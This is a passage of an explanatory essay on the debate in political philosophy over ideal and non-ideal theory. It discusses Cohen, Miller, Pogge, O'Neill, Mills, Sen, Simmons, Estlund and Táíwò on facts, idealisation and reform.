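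Cohen had anticipated this reply. He objected that Rawls designed the original position around the idea that people are free and equal, which is already a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini answer with three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, one wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and one wants equality. None can prove their view, so none is justified in imposing it, and each needs a solution that the others can also accept. But the supporter of hierarchy may ask why he owes the others a justification. If the answer is that they are his equals, the argument again relies on a moral principle, as Cohen objected.

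### Miller and Pogge reply

The political theorist David Miller denies that all basic principles are independent of facts. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, who criticises him, Miller thinks that basic political principles depend on general truths, such as Hume's claims that people's generosity is "confined" and that nature has made "scanty provision" for their wants.

Go (2023), in *Facts, principles, and global justice*, distinguishes two ways in which Miller thinks facts can support a principle without entailing it. One is that they can be evidence for it. For example, if a small bird in an English garden has an orange breast and a white wing-bar, it is probably a chaffinch, although a few other birds fit the description. Go objects that the bird's markings are evidence for another fact, and that Miller gives no example of evidence supporting a principle in the same way.

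Second, a fact can be a precondition of a principle. Liberty could not be important for its own sake unless human beings were able to make conscious choices. Cohen replied that a precondition is not a reason. A government can neither let people choose nor stop them from choosing unless they are able to choose. Because this ability is a precondition for both of these opposite instructions, it does not support either.

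Go adds that people still need a principle to decide which facts matter. Miller believes that states may control their borders, because they need to do so to secure social justice at home. The political theorist Joseph Carens believes that borders should generally be open, because people's prospects would then be much more equal. Both factual claims may be true, but neither determines whether justice among fellow citizens matters more than equality among all human beings, which people have to judge to decide between the two policies.

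Thomas Pogge, who studied under Rawls, challenges the second premise. He argues that Cohen never justifies extending our morality to "all possible worlds and contexts". The woman who believes in keeping promises may hold her principles only for human beings living roughly as they do now. When asked what she would believe if the facts were different, she can say that she has no view. Cohen admitted that it is bewildering to ask which principles we would affirm for adults who normally lived for only twenty-four hours.

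Cohen could answer that the woman still has to explain why the fact matters in the world she lives in. That seems right for ordinary facts, since she can imagine a village where people get by without promises and probably knows what she would think of it. But it is less clear that her principles would still hold in a world without death, need or pain. Pogge's reply is therefore more convincing for the basic facts of human life than for facts about a particular economy or class, which are the ones historical materialists usually cite.

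Other critics object to the picture of justification as a chain. In *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity*, Kai Nielsen argues that moral principles belong to a web of mutually supporting beliefs, some of them factual. Mandle makes a similar point about reflective equilibrium, in which people may justify a general principle by their confidence in a particular judgment. For example, a person can be more certain that slavery is wrong than of any abstract principle that explains why.

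In a comment on Mandle's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka distinguished explaining a truth from discovering it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered the law of gravity partly by watching things fall. Similarly, the wrongness of slavery could be evidence for a principle of equality that explains why slavery is wrong. On Hurka's reading, Cohen's argument is only about what explains moral truths, so people can still find those truths by going back and forth between principles and cases.

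Bertram reports that Cohen explicitly denied offering a view about how people acquire their principles. Marx could therefore be entirely right about why a Manchester manufacturer believes in equal liberty without contradicting Cohen's argument.

### Leaving facts out and assuming false ones

Even if the most basic principles don't rest on facts, people need facts to apply them, and philosophers can mishandle those facts. In a 1987 article, the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which leaves some facts out, from idealisation, which assumes things that are false. All general reasoning involves abstraction, but it doesn't have to involve idealisation.

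Suppose a philosopher proposes that a wage is fair if the worker agreed to it freely. The proposal does not mention savings, so it can apply to workers with or without them. If the philosopher then assumes that every worker can turn down a job and wait for a better one, she will conclude that any wage a worker accepts is fair. That assumption is an idealisation, and it gives the wrong result for a labourer who has food for only a week.

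O'Neill's own theory is very abstract. As Ronzoni and Valentini explain, she asks which principles all members of a group could adopt if they are only minimally rational and depend on each other to some unspecified degree. This rules out deception and coercion, because the victims cannot act on the same principle as the deceiver or bully. She does not assume that anyone is fully informed, independent or well behaved, so someone can reject idealisation and still defend principles for everybody.

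The philosopher Tamara Jugov argues that a theory of justice must not abstract away from the facts that make justice a problem, which she takes to be structures of social power and the ways people protest against them. A theory of wages might contain no false statements but leave out the fact that the employer owns the worker's house, and so miss one of the main reasons the worker accepts a low wage.

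### Mills on the causes and defects of ideal theory

Charles Mills used O'Neill's distinction to attack the kind of philosophy that Rawls had made dominant. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, Mills (2005) argues that ideal theory is partly ideological, meaning that it reflects a group's unjust privilege and helps to perpetuate that privilege. This combines claims about what causes philosophers to do ideal theory, what is wrong with it and what effects it has.

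His argument that ideal theory is defective begins with a list of idealisations, which Walters summarises in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*. Ideal theorists picture people as moral equals and treat domination as a deviation from this equality. They credit people with unrealistic mental capacities and say little or nothing about past oppression and its effects. They also assume that families, markets and courts work as they should, that people see their society clearly, and that everyone complies with the principles of justice.

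Mills thinks that ethics should guide action, and that ideal theory cannot guide people who live with the results of slavery or segregation. Suppose a city once barred Black families from its best neighbourhoods, and their grandchildren are now poorer than other residents. Principles for a city that never did this may show how housing should be distributed in the end, but not who owes the grandchildren compensation, or how much.

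Analytic political philosophy did neglect oppression and racial injustice. Mills (2012), in *Occupy Liberalism!*, cites Ann Cudd's observation that her *Analyzing Oppression* (2006) was the first book-length study of oppression in analytic philosophy. In his earlier article, he pointed out that only one of the 88 essays in a five-volume collection on Rawls was about race. He also noted that the libertarian Robert Nozick had made the correction of past injustice one of his three basic principles of justice, yet Nozick's book had led to little discussion of reparations for Black and Native Americans. Walters counted the works citing the book that mention reparations and found 18 from 1974 to 1984, 31 in the next decade, 78 in the one after that and 293 from 2004 to 2014. These totals are not adjusted for any growth in the number of works citing the book.

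Mills explains philosophers' neglect of race by their social background. The people who developed the dominant forms of liberalism were overwhelmingly middle-class or wealthy white men, so he finds it unsurprising that they tended to reproduce the privilege of their group. That is plausible, but philosophers may also have neglected race because Rawls told them to study justice first and injustice later, and because their careers depended on joining existing debates. To separate these explanations, one would have to compare philosophers of different backgrounds who had the same training.

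*Uncommon Features* (Táíwò 2022) describes the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu's theory of consensual democracy, an ideal form of government for African societies that draws mainly on the traditions of the Ashanti. Wiredu abstracted from the histories of particular countries because he wanted to guide political action across the continent after colonial rule. So experience of domination can also lead a philosopher to ideal theory. Mills could reply that he was explaining why philosophers in rich countries preferred ideal theory, and that their motives differed from Wiredu's.

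Social background may also bias philosophers in more than one direction. Mills argues that a group can be too privileged to notice racism, and liberal politics may also keep that group from taking seriously what people deserve. Miller, in *Doing Political Philosophy*, cites a 1999 survey in which 80 percent of American philosophers called themselves liberal and 5 percent conservative, compared with 18 and 37 percent of Americans as a whole. He suspects that this affects philosophers' intuitions about justice. For example, most people think that what someone deserves is central to fair pay, but few political philosophers do.

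Even if Mills is right about the causes, his claim about the defects needs a separate argument. A theory that offers no guidance on reparations is incomplete regardless of who wrote it. If Rawls's background did explain his choice of topic, his principles might still be correct for the society he described. The causal claim can help explain why so many intelligent readers overlooked the gap, and it gives philosophers a reason to look for other gaps.

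Mills's claim about effects needs a different kind of evidence. Walters gives the example of a committee that plans an underground railway without lifts. The members aren't prejudiced against disabled people, but they imagine passengers like themselves, so people who can't use stairs can't use the trains. The harm in this example is easy to trace. To show that ideal theory has similar effects outside universities, one would have to find policies that officials or voters would have judged differently if philosophers had written more about race.

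Some of the defects may be fixable within ideal theory. *Why Rawls's Ideal Theory Leaves the Well-Ordered Society Vulnerable to Structural Oppression* (2023) argues that Rawls relied too much on law and overlooked other powerful social norms. Suppose a town's laws are just and everyone obeys them, but by custom the majority don't marry or befriend members of a minority. New forms of bigotry could grow there without anyone breaking Rawls's rules. On this view, philosophers need to describe the ideal society better as well as study actual ones more.

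Mills did not think that the social origins of liberalism discredited its principles. In his 2012 article he blames liberalism's record on race, sex and class on the interests of dominant groups, not on any logic in its ideas. He urges radicals to keep its commitment to equal rights and apply it to everyone, as Engels's workers did when they took the bourgeoisie at its word. One of his reasons is that most Americans already accept that commitment. So although Mills explains in materialist terms why liberals excluded so many people, he relies on consistency to show that they were wrong to do so.

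### Whether reformers need an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen argues that reformers can do without an ideal of perfect justice, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the options people actually have. It isn't necessary because people can compare two options without it, just as they can find out which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is higher than both. It isn't sufficient because a society that resembles the ideal in more ways may be less just than one that resembles it in fewer. Similarly, a person who thinks red wine is best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains more red wine.

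People who disagree about perfect justice can still agree that one arrangement is more just than another. Sen points out that abolishing slavery became urgent because people saw that slavery was intolerable, and they did not first have to agree on what a perfectly just society would be like. The British campaign supports his point, since its members helped to end slavery without believing in full equality.

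The political philosopher A. John Simmons defends Rawls in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010). He argues that reformers need to know what they are aiming at, because a reform can make a society more just for now while making full justice harder to reach.

| | Now | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform A | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Reform B | 40 | 45 | 90 |

Reform A might give plantation workers better food and housing but permanently guarantee their owners' property. Reform B might help the workers less at first but let them buy land. Anyone who compares only the first ten years will choose A and lose the chance of a much better society.

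Sen could reply that reformers should compare both paths in full. They would then see that 90 is better than 60 without knowing what a society that scored 100 would be like. This answers Simmons's claim that reformers need an account of perfect justice. But they would still have to judge a society very different from their own, and nobody can do that by looking only at the next available step. Simmons also has to explain how much people living through the first ten years should give up for those who come later.

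David Estlund, who has tentatively defended Rawls against Cohen, argues in *Utopophobia* (2020) that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will never meet it. Miller objects that a principle has to give people reasons to act, and that telling someone to jump twenty feet into the air gives them none. He fears that political philosophers who ignore what is feasible end up lamenting the state of the world, and that this discourages people from working for smaller improvements.

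Estlund answers that being unable to do something is different from being unable to bring oneself to do it. One of his examples is a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and says he is too selfish to stop. Nothing prevents him from taking it home, so his selfishness does not excuse him. If millions of people are selfish in the same way, that does not excuse them either. A theory of justice that requires less selfishness may have no chance of success, but that does not make it false.

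This affects what we can conclude from evidence that circumstances affect people's motives. If people who grow up with tight kinship find it very hard to treat strangers impartially, Estlund can say that they may still be required to be impartial, and Miller can say that telling them so is useless until their circumstances change. Both could be right, because Estlund is talking about which standard is correct and Miller about what political philosophy should offer its readers. Cohen sided with Estlund and wrote that political philosophy should ask "not what we should do but what we should think".

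Táíwò defends ideal theory differently, using a point from the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li. Theories of justice contain models. People make claims about the actual world when they draw conclusions from these models, but the models themselves are not such claims. A map of an underground railway, for example, may show evenly spaced stations along straight lines. It is a good guide to where to change trains, but someone who uses it to estimate a walking distance may be badly wrong. The mistake is in what Táíwò calls the model-to-world inference.

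Rawls's society without racism can likewise help people understand what equal citizenship would involve. It becomes misleading if readers conclude that courts should ignore race today because judges in the model don't need to consider it. Táíwò thinks Mills should have directed his criticism at inferences like this one. That answers the charge that idealisation always distorts, but not the complaint that it leads philosophers to neglect racism. If they spend forty years studying a model without racism, they may draw no false conclusions from it and still learn very little about racism. Táíwò accepts that what a model leaves out affects what philosophers pay attention to.

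### Idealism and materialism

Jasper Friedrich reads the dispute over ideal theory as one between idealism and materialism. Broadly, idealists give ideas and reasoning priority over social conditions, and materialists do the reverse. The sources that critics of ideal theory draw on lend this reading some support. Mills suggests that the non-ideal approach goes back, at least in outline, to Marxism. In *Social freedom as ideology*, Ng (2025) compares Mills with Axel Honneth, who complains that political philosophy has lost touch with the analysis of society. She connects Honneth's objection to Hegel's criticism of Kant.

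Social conditions could have priority in two senses, either by explaining what people believe about justice or by determining what justice is. Cohen is a materialist in the first sense but firmly not in the second, and these positions are consistent. He therefore belongs with the materialists if Friedrich's contrast is about explanation, and with the idealists if it is about justification.

Some critics think non-ideal theorists have not moved far enough from Rawls. Van Wulven argues from a Marxian standpoint that they still judge every institution by a standard of justice fixed in advance. Van Wulven thinks they should stop talking about justice and study needs and production instead. This would avoid some of Rawls's idealisations. But anyone who studies needs and production still has to explain why unmet needs are a reason to change anything, and according to Cohen's argument, that explanation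 will include a principle.

Walters accepts that ideal theory can be ideological but thinks that non-ideal theory can be too. Theorists who insist on achievable, short-term goals rule out more radical proposals before anyone examines them, which may help to preserve an unjust society. Walters also regards the debate itself as ideological, because it keeps philosophers busy with their own methods instead of political problems. Walters suggests dropping the debate and moving between the two approaches as the problem requires, without a fixed rule for choosing.

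The charge does not fit every non-ideal theorist. Mills wanted to realise the ideal and thought studying injustice was the best way to do it. The charge fits better when people treat present limits as permanent. An adviser in 1790 who considered only what West Indian planters would accept might have recommended fewer floggings, but would not have recommended emancipation.
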